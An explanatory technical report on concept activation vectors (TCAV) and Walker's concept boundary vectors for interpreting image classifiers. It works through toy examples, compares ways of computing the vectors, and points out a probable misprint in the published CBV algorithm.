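# Concept activation vectors and concept boundary vectors in image classifiers

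## What does it mean for an image classifier to represent a concept as a direction?

A concept vector is a direction inside a neural network's internal computations that stands for something a person can name, such as "striped" or "the digit 0". Researchers compute concept vectors to find out what an image classifier has learned from its training images, because the network's raw internal numbers are hard to interpret. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known version, the concept activation vector (CAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. A simple classifier is trained to separate the network's internal responses to examples of the concept from its responses to other examples, and the CAV is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them. In December 2024 Thomas Walker proposed an alternative, the concept boundary vector (CBV), which summarises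 the short steps from one group to the other where the two groups lie closest.

The direct comparison of the two kinds of vector comes from a single preprint, by Walker alone. He ran the comparison mainly on a convolutional network (a standard design for images) trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and more briefly on a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

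### A classifier cut at one layer

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of an image and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The classifier computes the logits through a series of layers, and an analyst can stop after any layer and look at the intermediate result. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025), a paper on computing concept activation vectors (CAVs) quickly, writes the classifier split at that layer as f(x) = h(g(x)). Here g is the layers up to the split, which turn the image x into a list of numbers, and h is the remaining layers, which turn that list into logits. The list is the image's activation at that layer.

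A list of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. Similarly, a list of d activations is a point in a d-dimensional space, called activation space. In practice d is large. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) uses the activations just before the final classifier, which number 2,048 in ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and 1,280 in the smaller MobileNetV2. One step earlier, ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers for each of 49 positions in the image, which makes up the 100,352 dimensions that Schmalwasser and colleagues give for its last convolutional layer.

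Each layer has its own activation space, so a direction found in one layer has no meaning in another. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim such as "the network represents stripes as a direction" is well defined only once the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the dataset are specified.

### From example images to a cloud of points

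Examples define the concept. To define "striped", Kim and colleagues collect photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs. The concept need not be one of the network's classes, and the examples need not come from its training data. Some of their experiments used as few as 30 images from a search engine. Walker's summary of his work, *Concept Boundary Vectors*, uses a similar working definition of a concept as an idea that one can identify in one set of inputs and that is identifiably missing from another.

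The layers before the cut map each image in both sets to a point. The striped photographs form one cloud of activations and the other photographs form another. From here on, "striped" means only the contrast between those two clouds, and a different choice of photographs would give different clouds.

The second set can also illustrate a concept of its own. Kim and colleagues call the result a relative CAV, and Walker uses relative vectors throughout. A relative vector points from a source concept to a target concept, so 0_6 is the vector from the digit 6 to the digit 0. 0_6 and 0_8 need not be the same direction, because turning a 6 into a 0 requires different changes than turning an 8 into a 0.

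Whether researchers find a direction can depend on how they define the contrast. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and co-workers on a language model trained on games of Othello. Linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white ones in the model's activations with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%.

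### Hyperplanes, normals and cosine similarity

Suppose a toy network's activations have just two numbers, z1 and z2. In this invented example, three striped photographs have activations (4, 3), (6, 2) and (5, 5), and three plain ones have activations (1, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 3).

The line 3·z1 + 4·z2 = 18 separates the striped points from the plain points. The left-hand side equals 24, 26 and 35 for the striped points, and 11, 10 and 12 for the plain points. It is the dot product of w = (3, 4) and z = (z1, z2), which is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. With b = −18, the line is the set of points where w · z + b = 0. The same equation describes a plane in three dimensions and a hyperplane in higher dimensions, always with one dimension fewer than the space around it.

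The vector w is perpendicular to the line and is called its normal. It points towards the striped side, where w · z + b is positive. Doubling both w and b doesn't change the line, so researchers usually divide w by its length to get a unit normal. The length of (3, 4) is 5, so the unit normal is (0.6, 0.8). Dividing w · z + b by this length gives the distance from a point to the line, so the striped photograph at (4, 3) is (24 − 18)/5 = 1.2 units away.

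Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (1, 0) it is 3/5 = 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. Kim and colleagues used it to rank pictures by how closely their activations align with a CAV. When they ranked pictures of stripes against a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes.

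Whether a cosine counts as small depends on the number of dimensions. For two random directions in d dimensions, the root mean square cosine is 1/√d, which is 0.71 in the plane but only about 0.02 in the 2,048 dimensions of ResNet-50's last activation. A cosine of 0.2 there is low, but it is still roughly nine times the typical size for random directions.

### Three things that go by the name of boundary

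Much of the confusion about CAVs and CBVs comes from the word "boundary", which people use for three different objects.

One hyperplane comes from a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that an analyst trains on a layer's activations after the network has finished training. Alain and Bengio introduced the idea in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The line 3·z1 + 4·z2 = 18 could be such a hyperplane. The network doesn't use it. A CAV is the normal of this hyperplane that points towards the concept's region, as *α-TCAV* (2026) restates the definition.

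A direction can also come from the gap between the two clouds, an empty stretch of activation space. The gap has no equation, but one can measure the segments that cross it. In the toy example, the closest pair is the plain photograph at (2, 1) and the striped one at (4, 3), and the step from the first to the second has direction (0.71, 0.71). A CBV is the direction that best agrees with many such steps. *Concept Boundary Vectors* explains that many linear classifiers separate the same two sets well yet yield different vectors, so Walker looked for something determined by the points themselves. The line 3·z1 + 4·z2 = 18, for example, is only one of infinitely many that separate these six points.

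The class boundary does belong to the network. It is the set of activations at which the network gives two classes equal logits. If the toy network has the classes "zebra" and "horse", with logits 2·z1 + z2 − 3 and z1 + z2, the boundary is where z1 = 3. The gradient of the difference between the two logits is normal to the boundary. This gradient lists how fast the difference changes as each number in the activation grows. Here the difference is z1 − 3, so the gradient is (1, 0).

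The same six points therefore give three directions: (0.6, 0.8) for the probe, (0.71, 0.71) for the closest pair and (1, 0) for the class boundary. The first two have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with each other, and of 0.60 and 0.71 respectively with the third. All three corresponding lines separate the photographs without error, so the directions differ in how they affect the network's output but not in accuracy on these examples. Starting from the plain photograph at (2, 1), it takes a move of 1 unit along (1, 0) to change the output from "horse" to "zebra", about 1.4 units along the closest-pair direction and about 1.7 along the probe direction.

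In a real network, the boundary between two classes is a hyperplane only at the last layer before the logits. As *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) shows, each logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so the normal to the boundary between "lion" and "tiger" is the lion's weights minus the tiger's. In earlier layers, the boundary generally curves and its normal changes from point to point. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) presents a method for finding the smallest change to an image that alters its classification. The method handles curved boundaries by replacing each one with its flat approximation at the current point, taking a step, and repeating.

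*Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) and *Dynamics to decision* (2026) count a point as lying on the decision boundary only if two classes tie for the highest score. This restriction matters when there are more than two classes. If the digits 0 and 6 tie at a point where 8 scores higher than both, crossing that tie does not change the prediction.

Neither the CAV nor the CBV is defined using the network's class boundaries. For a concept like "striped" this would be impossible, because a network with no "striped" class has no logit for stripes. In Walker's main experiments, however, the concepts are the ten digits, which are also the network's classes, so there is a class boundary between 0 and 6, for example. It is reasonable to expect both vectors to point roughly across that boundary, but neither definition guarantees it, so it has to be measured.

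### What any concept vector takes for granted

Walker names two assumptions behind every concept vector and labels them A1 and A2.

A1 is linear separability, which means that some hyperplane has all the target's activations on one side and all the source's on the other. *Sparsity-Probe* (2021) equivalently defines two sets of points as linearly separable if their convex hulls do not meet. A set's convex hull is the shape a rubber sheet would form if stretched around its points.

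When the concepts are the network's own classes, A1 is almost guaranteed to hold near the output. The last step of the network is linear, so a network that classifies correctly must already have linearly separated the classes at the layer before. Alain and Bengio found that the linear separability of the classes increased steadily with depth. Other concepts have no such guarantee. Crabbé and van der Schaar imagine a network with the classes tiger, lion, cow and zebra. If the four clusters lie at the corners of a square, with tiger and zebra diagonally opposite, a straight line can separate any one animal from the rest, but no straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones. This constructed example depends on the clusters lying in a plane (at the corners of a tetrahedron, any two could be separated from the other two), but it shows that separable classes do not imply separable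 concepts.

The more practical problem with A1 is that small samples satisfy it too easily. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 everyday concepts on ResNet-50 activations, using 50 images that contained the concept and 50 that did not. All 148 concepts were perfectly separable on their training images, but the probes averaged 81% accuracy on new images, where guessing would give 50%. The perfect separation is mostly a result of dimensionality. In a space with at least 99 dimensions, some hyperplane can split 100 points in general position into any two groups, even groups chosen by coin toss. A perfect training score is therefore almost no evidence for A1, which has to be tested on images the probe has not seen.

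Even true separability does not show that the network uses the concept. In later work, *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026), Walker, Humayun and colleagues observe that a later layer can map two well-separated clouds of activations to the same output, for instance if its weights are all zero. They also claim that a network can represent two sets of inputs as distinct features only if their activations are separable at some layer. Their argument for this claim is weaker because it assumes a single neuron that is active for every input in one set and inactive for every input in the other.

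A2, homogeneity, requires each cloud to be uniform enough that one direction describes the relation between the concepts for all of its points. A1 does not guarantee this. For example, the plain photographs could lie near (0, 0) and the striped ones in two clusters, with zebras near (4, 0) and tigers near (0, 4). The line z1 + z2 = 2 separates striped from plain, so A1 holds. But the directions to the zebras and the tigers are at right angles, and the direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with either. A plain photograph moved 4 units along it ends up at about (2.8, 2.8), about 3 units from both clusters, in a region with no striped photographs.

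Walker offers three interpretations of a cloud with such irregularities: the network may not have singled out the concept by that layer, the cloud may contain a sub-concept that the network needs to keep separate, or the network may use the concept non-linearly. Non-linear use does occur, at least in language models. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions, and Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form, which covers all features, from a weak form, which covers only some. The days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle, are one counterexample to the strong form. They also show that A1 is a weak requirement. If the seven days are points around a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so a probe for "Tuesday" would succeed, but its normal would not show that the days form a cycle.

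The evidence is less settled for vision models. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), an analysis of the vision model DINO, proposes that the model represents concepts as convex regions of activation space instead of single directions, and describes its empirical support as preliminary. If the proposal is right, a single direction can still point from one region to another, but it doesn't show how wide each region is or where an image's activation falls within it.

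## What is a concept activation vector, and how is it computed?

Kim and colleagues designed the concept activation vector (CAV) for analysts who have a finished network and don't want to retrain or modify it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of images that show the concept and a set that don't.
2. Run both sets through the network up to the chosen layer and record the activations. A convolutional layer produces a grid with a width, a height and a number of channels, so the analyst flattens it into one long list.
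3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. Take the unit normal of the classifier's hyperplane that points towards the concept's examples.

In the toy example with six photographs, the CAV could be (0.6, 0.8).

Kim and colleagues also used the classifier's accuracy on held-out images as a rough guide to where in a network a concept becomes available. Accuracy was high for colours at every layer, while for objects and people it rose in the higher layers.

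### Setting one concept against another

CAVs trained against random photographs tend to be far from orthogonal when their concepts are related, such as brown hair and black hair, presumably because both vectors also point towards hair. A relative CAV avoids this by replacing the random photographs with images of a second concept. A classifier trained to separate brown hair from black hair relies little on features that the two sets share. The dot product of an image's activation with the resulting vector measures whether the image is closer to brown hair or black hair.

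A concept activation vector (CAV) contrasts one concept with either a single other concept or several pooled together. Kim and colleagues used the pooled version for textures, for example contrasting stripes with dots and meshes. Walker's comparison of CAVs with concept boundary vectors (CBVs) uses single pairs of digits, such as 0_6. Ten digits give 90 ordered pairs, but swapping target and source only reverses a CAV's sign (apart from randomness in training), so the 90 CAVs lie along 45 lines.

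### Conceptual sensitivity and the TCAV score

To test whether the network uses a concept, Kim and colleagues measure how a class's logit responds when an activation moves a little way along the CAV. Let h_k(g(x)) be the logit for class k as a function of the activation g(x), and v the unit CAV. The conceptual sensitivity is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h_k(g(x) + ε·v) − h_k(g(x))] / ε = ∇h_k(g(x)) · v.

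Here ∇h_k is the gradient of the logit. If S(x) = 2, a step of 0.01 along the CAV raises the logit by about 0.02.

S(x) describes one image. Testing with CAVs (TCAV) summarises a whole class by the share of its images with positive sensitivity:

TCAV score = (number of class-k images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class-k images).

Here are invented gradients of the "zebra" logit for four zebra photographs. The table gives S for the CAV (0.6, 0.8) and for a slightly different one, (0.71, 0.71), which another training run might produce.

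| Photograph | Gradient | S with (0.6, 0.8) | S with (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | 0 |
| D | (1, −1) | −0.2 | 0 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive with the first CAV, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Only two are positive with the second CAV, so the score is 0.5. *α-TCAV* interprets a score near 1 as a mostly positive influence, near 0.5 as neutral, and near 0 as mostly negative. Switching from the first CAV to the second would therefore change the conclusion, even though the two are nearly parallel.

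The score's main weakness is that it uses only the sign of S. In the example, making photograph A's gradient a hundred times larger would leave the score at 0.75, while a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of S for photograph C. Kim and colleagues knew that the score ignores magnitude and noted that one could use a different measure.

The formula has two more limits. At the last layer before the logits, each logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient, and therefore S, is the same for every image. The TCAV score at that layer can only be 0 or 1. The second limit is that S measures how fast one class's logit changes, not how fast its lead over other classes changes. If the logits for "zebra" and "horse" rise at the same rate along a CAV, both classes can get a TCAV score of 1, even though moving along the CAV never changes which logit is larger.

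### The significance test

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, including two random ones. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues keep the concept images fixed and retrain the classifier against many different batches of random images, typically 500 times. Each run gives a TCAV score. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √number of runs).

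They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter significance threshold for testing more than one hypothesis. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" got a high score for the class "zebra", but the score failed this significance test.

At the last layer, a CAV trained on two random sets scores either 0 or 1, each about half the time. A single run could therefore give a meaningless concept a perfect score, while the average over many runs would be near 0.5.

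A small effect can pass the test. Suppose 500 runs average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is 0.0045 and t is about 4.5, which is easily significant, though the concept raises the logit for barely more than half of the images. The test also doesn't measure how the result would change with different concept images, because those stay fixed.

Using more random images per run does not necessarily make the TCAV score more stable. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV trained by logistic regression falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. Their experiments on images, tables, text and vision-language models were consistent with this. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to images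 with sensitivities near zero, like C and D above, whose signs keep changing however precise the CAV becomes. For stable scores, they recommend dividing a fixed supply of random images among many runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

*α-TCAV* recommends training one CAV on all the images instead of dividing them among several. It replaces each image's yes-or-no value with Φ(S/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ is the standard deviation of S that comes from sampling the images. A sensitivity far from zero still counts as nearly 0 or 1, but one near zero counts as about a half. With τ = 0.2 for all four zebra photographs, the smoothed score is 0.75 for both CAVs in the table, whereas the original score drops from 0.75 to 0.5. The paper also gives a smoother version of this score that, if CAVs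 are normally distributed with a known covariance, matches the expected multi-run average with no larger variance. These recommendations are compatible with averaging over runs, which helps if one keeps the original yes-or-no score and is also a way of smoothing it.

### Does the score track what a network uses?

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many results were sensible, such as high scores for "red" in fire engines and "striped" in zebras. Others, such as a high score for "female" in the class "apron", suggested biases. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, a type of aneurysm typical of a higher grade scored fairly high for the mild grade. This was consistent with a known error, in which the network often graded mild cases one level too high.

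These results are plausible, but the researchers had no independent record of what the networks used, so they built a test with an approximate ground truth. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one. A noise level set the chance that a random word would replace the correct caption. At 0% every cab picture had the word "cab" at the bottom, and at 100% the captions were useless. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level.

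A network could learn from the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, each network was tested on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had been using the picture. One CAV was then trained for each class's picture and another for its caption, using images with all the pixels outside the caption shuffled.

For cabs, accuracy without captions showed that the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption at every noise level, even when the captions were always right. The TCAV score for the picture concept was also high. For cucumbers, the networks relied sometimes on the caption and sometimes on the picture. Both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture concept rose with the noise level.

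This is the best evidence in the original paper that TCAV scores reflect what a network uses, but the test covers only four networks and two concepts that are easy to separate. The match is judged by comparing the scores with accuracies. The test doesn't show that TCAV can distinguish concepts that usually appear together, like a zebra's stripes and mane.

A study of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification, used the same networks. Fifty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each looked at maps from one network, trained with either 0% or 100% noise. Each person did six tasks, one for every combination of three classes and two kinds of map. In each task, they saw four images with their maps, rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and rated their own confidence.

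People using the maps identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between the picture and the caption or picked the wrong one.

The study is good evidence that these maps misled people about these networks. But the participants never saw any TCAV scores, so the study doesn't show that people would have understood the networks better with TCAV.

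### Which classifier?

Step 3 doesn't specify which linear classifier to use, and the choice affects the vector. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the original TCAV code uses a linear support vector machine by default and also offers logistic regression. Other researchers have since proposed ways to compute a vector without training a classifier, and they also call the results CAVs.

In the formulas below, z_i is the activation of example i, and y_i is 1 for the concept's examples and −1 for the others. The vectors m₊, m₋ and m are the average activations of the concept's examples, the other examples and all examples, respectively. The number λ sets the strength of a penalty on long weight vectors.

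| Method | How it finds w |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | minimise Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i(w · z_i + b))) + λ‖w‖² |
| Support vector machine | minimise Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w · z_i + b)) + λ‖w‖² |
| Ridge regression | minimise Σ (y_i − w · z_i − b)² + λ‖w‖² |
| Difference of means | w = m₊ − m₋ |
| Pattern-CAV | w = Cov(z, y) / Var(y) |
| FastCAV | w = m₊ − m |

The methods differ mainly in how much weight they give to examples far from the boundary. A support vector machine ignores any example that is on the correct side by a sufficient margin, so its hyperplane depends only on the remaining examples, the support vectors. Logistic regression models the probability that an activation belongs to the concept as 1/(1 + exp(−(w · z + b))). Every example influences the fit, but less so as the predicted probability of its correct class approaches 1. (Without the penalty, the weights would grow without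 bound on perfectly separable data.) Ridge regression fits w · z + b to targets of 1 and −1, so even an example far out on the correct side affects the hyperplane. A difference of means weights every example within a set equally.

For the six toy photographs, the two methods give directions about 27 degrees apart, though both separate the photographs perfectly. The three plain photographs lie on the line z1 + z2 = 3, and the nearest striped one lies on z1 + z2 = 7. A support vector machine with a weak penalty therefore places its boundary at z1 + z2 = 5, whose unit normal is (0.71, 0.71). The average activations are (5, 3.33) for the striped photographs and (1, 2) for the plain ones. Their difference is (4, 1.33), or (0.95, 0.32) at unit length.

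Ridge regression gives (0.87, 0.49) without a penalty and approaches the difference of means, (0.95, 0.32), as λ grows. More generally, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept Activation Vectors* that when the two sets have equally many examples and λ is large enough, ridge regression gives a vector in approximately the same direction as the difference of means.

### Three names for one direction

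The difference of means, Pattern-CAV and FastCAV look like three methods, but they give the same direction.

FastCAV, which Schmalwasser and colleagues introduced, points from the average of all examples to the average of the concept's examples. If there are n₊ concept examples and n₋ others, then m = (n₊·m₊ + n₋·m₋)/(n₊ + n₋). Substituting this into the formula for FastCAV gives

m₊ − m = [n₋/(n₊ + n₋)] · (m₊ − m₋).

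The factor in front is positive, so it changes the vector's length but not its direction. For two sets of equal size, it is ½. In the toy example, the average of all six photographs is (3, 2.67), and FastCAV gives (2, 0.67), half of (4, 1.33).

Pattern-CAV predicts each number in the activation from the label, rather than the label from the activation as is usual, to try to keep unrelated noise out of the vector. Because there are only two labels, the best-fitting line for each number passes through the averages of the two groups, so its slope is proportional to the difference between those averages.

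*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for computing CAVs on the final representations of three large vision models. These three methods kept getting the same scores, and the cosine similarities between their vectors were above 0.99 in all experiments. The paper then shows that the methods are equivalent when the labels are binary and the two sets are equally large, so their results can differ only by rounding errors. As the formula above shows, FastCAV doesn't need equal sets for this equivalence once the vectors have unit length, which Schnoor and colleagues also note.

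The same benchmark used CelebA, a set of face photographs labelled with attributes such as "bald" and "smiling", to test how similar the vectors for different concepts were. For each concept, Zaigrajew and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between its vector and the most similar vector for another concept. With DINOv2, one of the three vision models, this averaged 0.82 for the difference of means, but only 0.30 and 0.17 for two trained classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine. The difference of means thus often gave two attributes nearly the same direction. This could be because attributes such as moustaches and neckties both occur mostly in photographs of men, and averages pick up everything that differs between photographs with an attribute and those without it.

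Zaigrajew and colleagues also added watermarks to photographs and tried to undo the watermarks' effect on the classification by removing the CAV's direction from the activations. In the two watermark tests they highlight, which used another of the models, the difference of means came closer to restoring the original accuracy than one of the trained classifiers, the support vector machine, did.

A result about "CAVs" may therefore depend on which kind the researchers used. For instance, *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) defines a CAV as a difference of means and uses image segments showing other concepts as the negative examples. From here on, this report uses "CAV" only for the normal of a trained linear classifier and calls a difference of means by that name.

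### Is FastCAV equivalent to a support vector machine?

Schmalwasser and colleagues make the stronger claim that, under certain assumptions, FastCAV and a linear support vector machine find the same direction. Their argument uses Fisher's linear discriminant, an older method for separating two groups. The normal to its boundary is proportional to Σ⁻¹(m₊ − m₋), where m₊ and m₋ are the group averages and the matrix Σ describes how the activations spread around them.

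Under the argument's assumptions, both groups follow normal distributions, are equally large and have the same spread in every direction. Σ is then a multiple of the identity matrix, and Fisher's normal reduces to the difference of means. The connection to the support vector machine relies on an earlier result by Shashua, that a support vector machine finds the same direction as Fisher's method applied to the support vectors alone. When activations have far more dimensions than there are examples, most examples tend to become support vectors, so Fisher's method on the support vectors is roughly Fisher's method on all examples.

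The paper acknowledges that these assumptions are strong. The last step is also approximate, because it covers only "most examples". The toy example has two dimensions and six points with uneven spread, so it breaks the assumptions, and its two directions differ by 27 degrees.

In real networks, the two methods produce similar but not identical vectors. Schmalwasser and colleagues computed both kinds of vector for many concepts in seven networks, using 60 concept images and 60 random images each time. The average cosine similarity between the two methods ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, or angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees. This is far more similarity than chance would produce in spaces with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. The two methods distinguished concept images from random ones about equally well, and FastCAV was on average 46 times faster.

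Support vector machine CAVs also varied a lot from run to run. When Schmalwasser and colleagues kept the concept images and changed only the random ones, the average cosine similarity between two of these CAVs for the same concept was between 0.22 and 0.45, depending on the network. For FastCAV it was between 0.60 and 0.83. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the difference partly to randomness in the training algorithm, which FastCAV doesn't have. At these sample sizes, a support vector machine CAV was typically more similar to the FastCAV vector than to another support vector machine CAV.

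## What is a concept boundary vector, and how is it computed?

Walker wanted a vector that is less arbitrary than a CAV, which, according to his summary of his work, *Concept Boundary Vectors*, can depend even on the values from which training starts. His hypothesis is that much of the meaning of a relationship between two concepts lies in the shape of the boundary between their activations. He therefore uses only the activations near the gap between the two clouds, in three steps:

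1. Select pairs of activations, one from each cloud, that face each other across the gap.
2. Turn each pair into a unit vector that points from the source activation to the target activation. Walker calls these boundary normal vectors.
3. Find the one direction that is most similar, on average, to all the boundary normal vectors. This is the concept boundary vector (CBV).

### Choosing the pairs

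The algorithm forms candidate pairs by matching each target activation with its nearest neighbour among the source activations, and each source activation with its nearest neighbour among the target activations.

Many of these candidate pairs give little information about the gap between the clouds, because even an activation on the far side of its cloud has a nearest neighbour in the other cloud. The segment between them passes through much of the activation's own cloud before reaching the gap. The algorithm therefore keeps an activation's candidate pair only if that activation is the nearest neighbour of at least one activation in the other cloud.

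Here is the procedure for the six toy photographs, with "striped" as the target and "plain" as the source. The striped photograph at (5, 5) is 5 units from both (1, 2) and (2, 1), so we assume the program picks (1, 2).

| Photograph | Nearest in the other cloud | Distance | Is it the nearest neighbour of a photograph there? | Candidate pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped (4, 3) | Plain (2, 1) | 2.83 | Yes, of all three | Kept |
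| Striped (6, 2) | Plain (2, 1) | 4.12 | No | Dropped |
| Striped (5, 5) | Plain (1, 2) | 5.00 | No | Dropped |
| Plain (2, 1) | Striped (4, 3) | 2.83 | Yes, of (4, 3) and (6, 2) | Kept (same pair as the first row) |
| Plain (1, 2) | Striped (4, 3) | 3.16 | Yes, of (5, 5) | Kept |
| Plain (0, 3) | Striped (4, 3) | 4.00 | No | Dropped |

Two different pairs remain. The striped photograph at (4, 3) and the plain one at (2, 1) are mutual nearest neighbours, meaning each is the other's nearest. The pair of (4, 3) and (1, 2) is not mutual, because (4, 3) is closer to (2, 1). Walker's rule keeps this pair only because (5, 5) has (1, 2) as its nearest neighbour. The rule therefore keeps more pairs than one that requires mutual nearest neighbours.

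The rule also determines the number of pairs, though Walker doesn't give a formula. It is the number of target activations that are the nearest neighbour of some source activation, plus the number of source activations that are the nearest neighbour of some target activation, minus the number of mutual pairs, which would otherwise be counted twice. In the toy example this is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. There is always at least one pair, because the source and target activations with the smallest distance between them are mutual nearest neighbours.

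### Averaging the boundary normal vectors

For a target activation a₊ and a source activation a₋ that form a pair, the boundary normal vector is

u = (a₊ − a₋) / ‖a₊ − a₋‖.

Dividing by the length gives equal weight to pairs across wide and narrow parts of the gap. The two pairs in the toy example give (0.71, 0.71) and (0.95, 0.32).

Walker then fits a vector v to these by optimisation. He adjusts v to make it more similar to individual boundary normal vectors, 10,000 times in total. If v has unit length, however, there is an exact solution that needs no optimisation. Let u₁, …, u_N be the boundary normal vectors, ū their average and R the length of ū. Since v and each u are unit vectors, v · u is their cosine similarity, and the average loss is

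average of (1 − v · u) = 1 − v · ū = 1 − R·cos θ,

where θ is the angle between v and ū. The loss is smallest when θ is zero, so the CBV is simply ū / R, the average of the boundary normal vectors rescaled to unit length. In the toy example the average is (0.83, 0.51), R is 0.97 and the CBV is (0.85, 0.53).

The remaining loss is 1 − R, which measures how much the boundary normal vectors differ in direction. R is 1 if they all point the same way and 0 if they cancel out completely, in which case no direction is better than any other and the CBV is undefined. R is also the average cosine similarity between the CBV and the boundary normal vectors, so it is a rough check of assumption A2 (homogeneity) along the boundary. A low R means that a single direction describes the relationship poorly.

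The closed form shows how a CBV differs from the difference of means, a method that Wenkmann and Garreau credit to a 2019 work by Martin. Averaging a₊ − a₋ over every pair of a target and a source activation gives exactly the difference of means. A CBV uses only the pairs along the gap and scales each difference to the same length.

*Concept Boundary Vectors* also argues that the CBV's objective determines a direction more precisely than a classifier's does. Walker rotated both kinds of vector away from their trained positions, in two and three dimensions, and plotted the losses. The CBV's loss rose more sharply, while the classifier's loss stayed low over a fairly wide range of angles, presumably because a slightly rotated hyperplane often still separates the two sets. The difference in steepness is hard to interpret because the two losses are on different scales. The CBV's loss is also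 quite flat near its minimum, where a 10-degree rotation adds at most 0.015. A better argument is that the CBV's loss has exactly one minimum whenever R is above zero, so the starting point of the optimisation doesn't matter.

### What if the vector's length is free?

A footnote in the paper gives the loss as |1 − v · u|. The absolute value makes no difference if v is a unit vector, because v · u can't exceed 1. But if training also changes the length of v, the problem becomes a regression to find the v whose dot products with all the boundary normal vectors are as close as possible to 1. That v can point in a different direction from the best unit vector.

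Suppose two boundary normal vectors are (1, 0) and a third is (0, 1). Their average is (0.67, 0.33), so the unit-length solution is (0.89, 0.45), which is closer to the more common direction. If v can have any length, v = (1, 1) has a dot product of 1 with all three vectors, and the loss is zero. Its direction is (0.71, 0.71), about 18 degrees from the unit-length solution, and it gives the rare direction as much influence as the common one. Because (1, 1) is 1.41 units long, it would inflate the result of any test that moves activations by a multiple of v, unless the analyst rescales it first.

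Walker most likely intended the unit-length version. The paper describes the goal as maximising the average cosine similarity, and his summary describes the CBV as the vector "most aligned" with the boundary normal vectors. Both descriptions are only about direction. But the paper doesn't state whether the optimisation kept v at unit length, and we could only find out from the code behind the experiments. From here on, "CBV" means the rescaled average.

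### A misprint in the published algorithm

The algorithm in the appendix of *Concept Boundary Vectors* doesn't select the pairs described above. It correctly builds two lists of candidate pairs, one for the target activations and one for the source activations. It also filters the target list correctly, keeping a pair only if its target activation is the nearest neighbour of some source activation.

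The next loop should filter the source list, but as printed it runs over the target list again and keeps each pair whose source activation is the nearest neighbour of some target activation. Every pair on the target list meets that condition, because each was formed by matching a target activation with its nearest source activation. The loop therefore keeps one pair for every target activation, including those on the far side of the cloud, and never uses the source list.

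Walker's description in words has its own error (it calls an activation the closest one to itself), but it otherwise clearly describes filtering both lists. Two of his remarks also fit only the version that filters both. He reports that the number of pairs falls in the later layers of the vision transformer, whereas the printed version would give the same number at every layer, one for each target image. He also refers to "the relatively few identified boundary points" in the digit network.

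This makes it likely that the error is only in the printed text. One could test this without the code by checking whether the CBV for 0_6 is the exact opposite of the CBV for 6_0. The intended version treats both clouds alike, so swapping target and source leaves the pairs unchanged and reverses every boundary normal vector. The 90 CBVs for the ten digits would then lie along 45 lines, as the CAVs do. The printed version lacks this symmetry. For the toy photographs, it gives (0.85, 0.53) from plain to striped and (−0.93, −0.36) from striped to plain, which are about 11 degrees short of being opposites. The first vector happens to match the intended result to two decimal places.

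### How few activations decide the result

A given set of activations determines a unique CBV, apart from ties, but the CBV can change a lot when the images change. In the toy example, the striped photograph at (5, 5) is in neither of the selected pairs, but its position determines whether one of them is selected. If it moves slightly left to (4.9, 5), its nearest neighbour is (1, 2), both pairs remain and the CBV is (0.85, 0.53). If it moves slightly right to (5.1, 5), its nearest neighbour is (2, 1), only one pair remains and the CBV turns by 13 degrees to (0.71, 0.71). With thousands of activations, one such change would normally affect the CBV much less.

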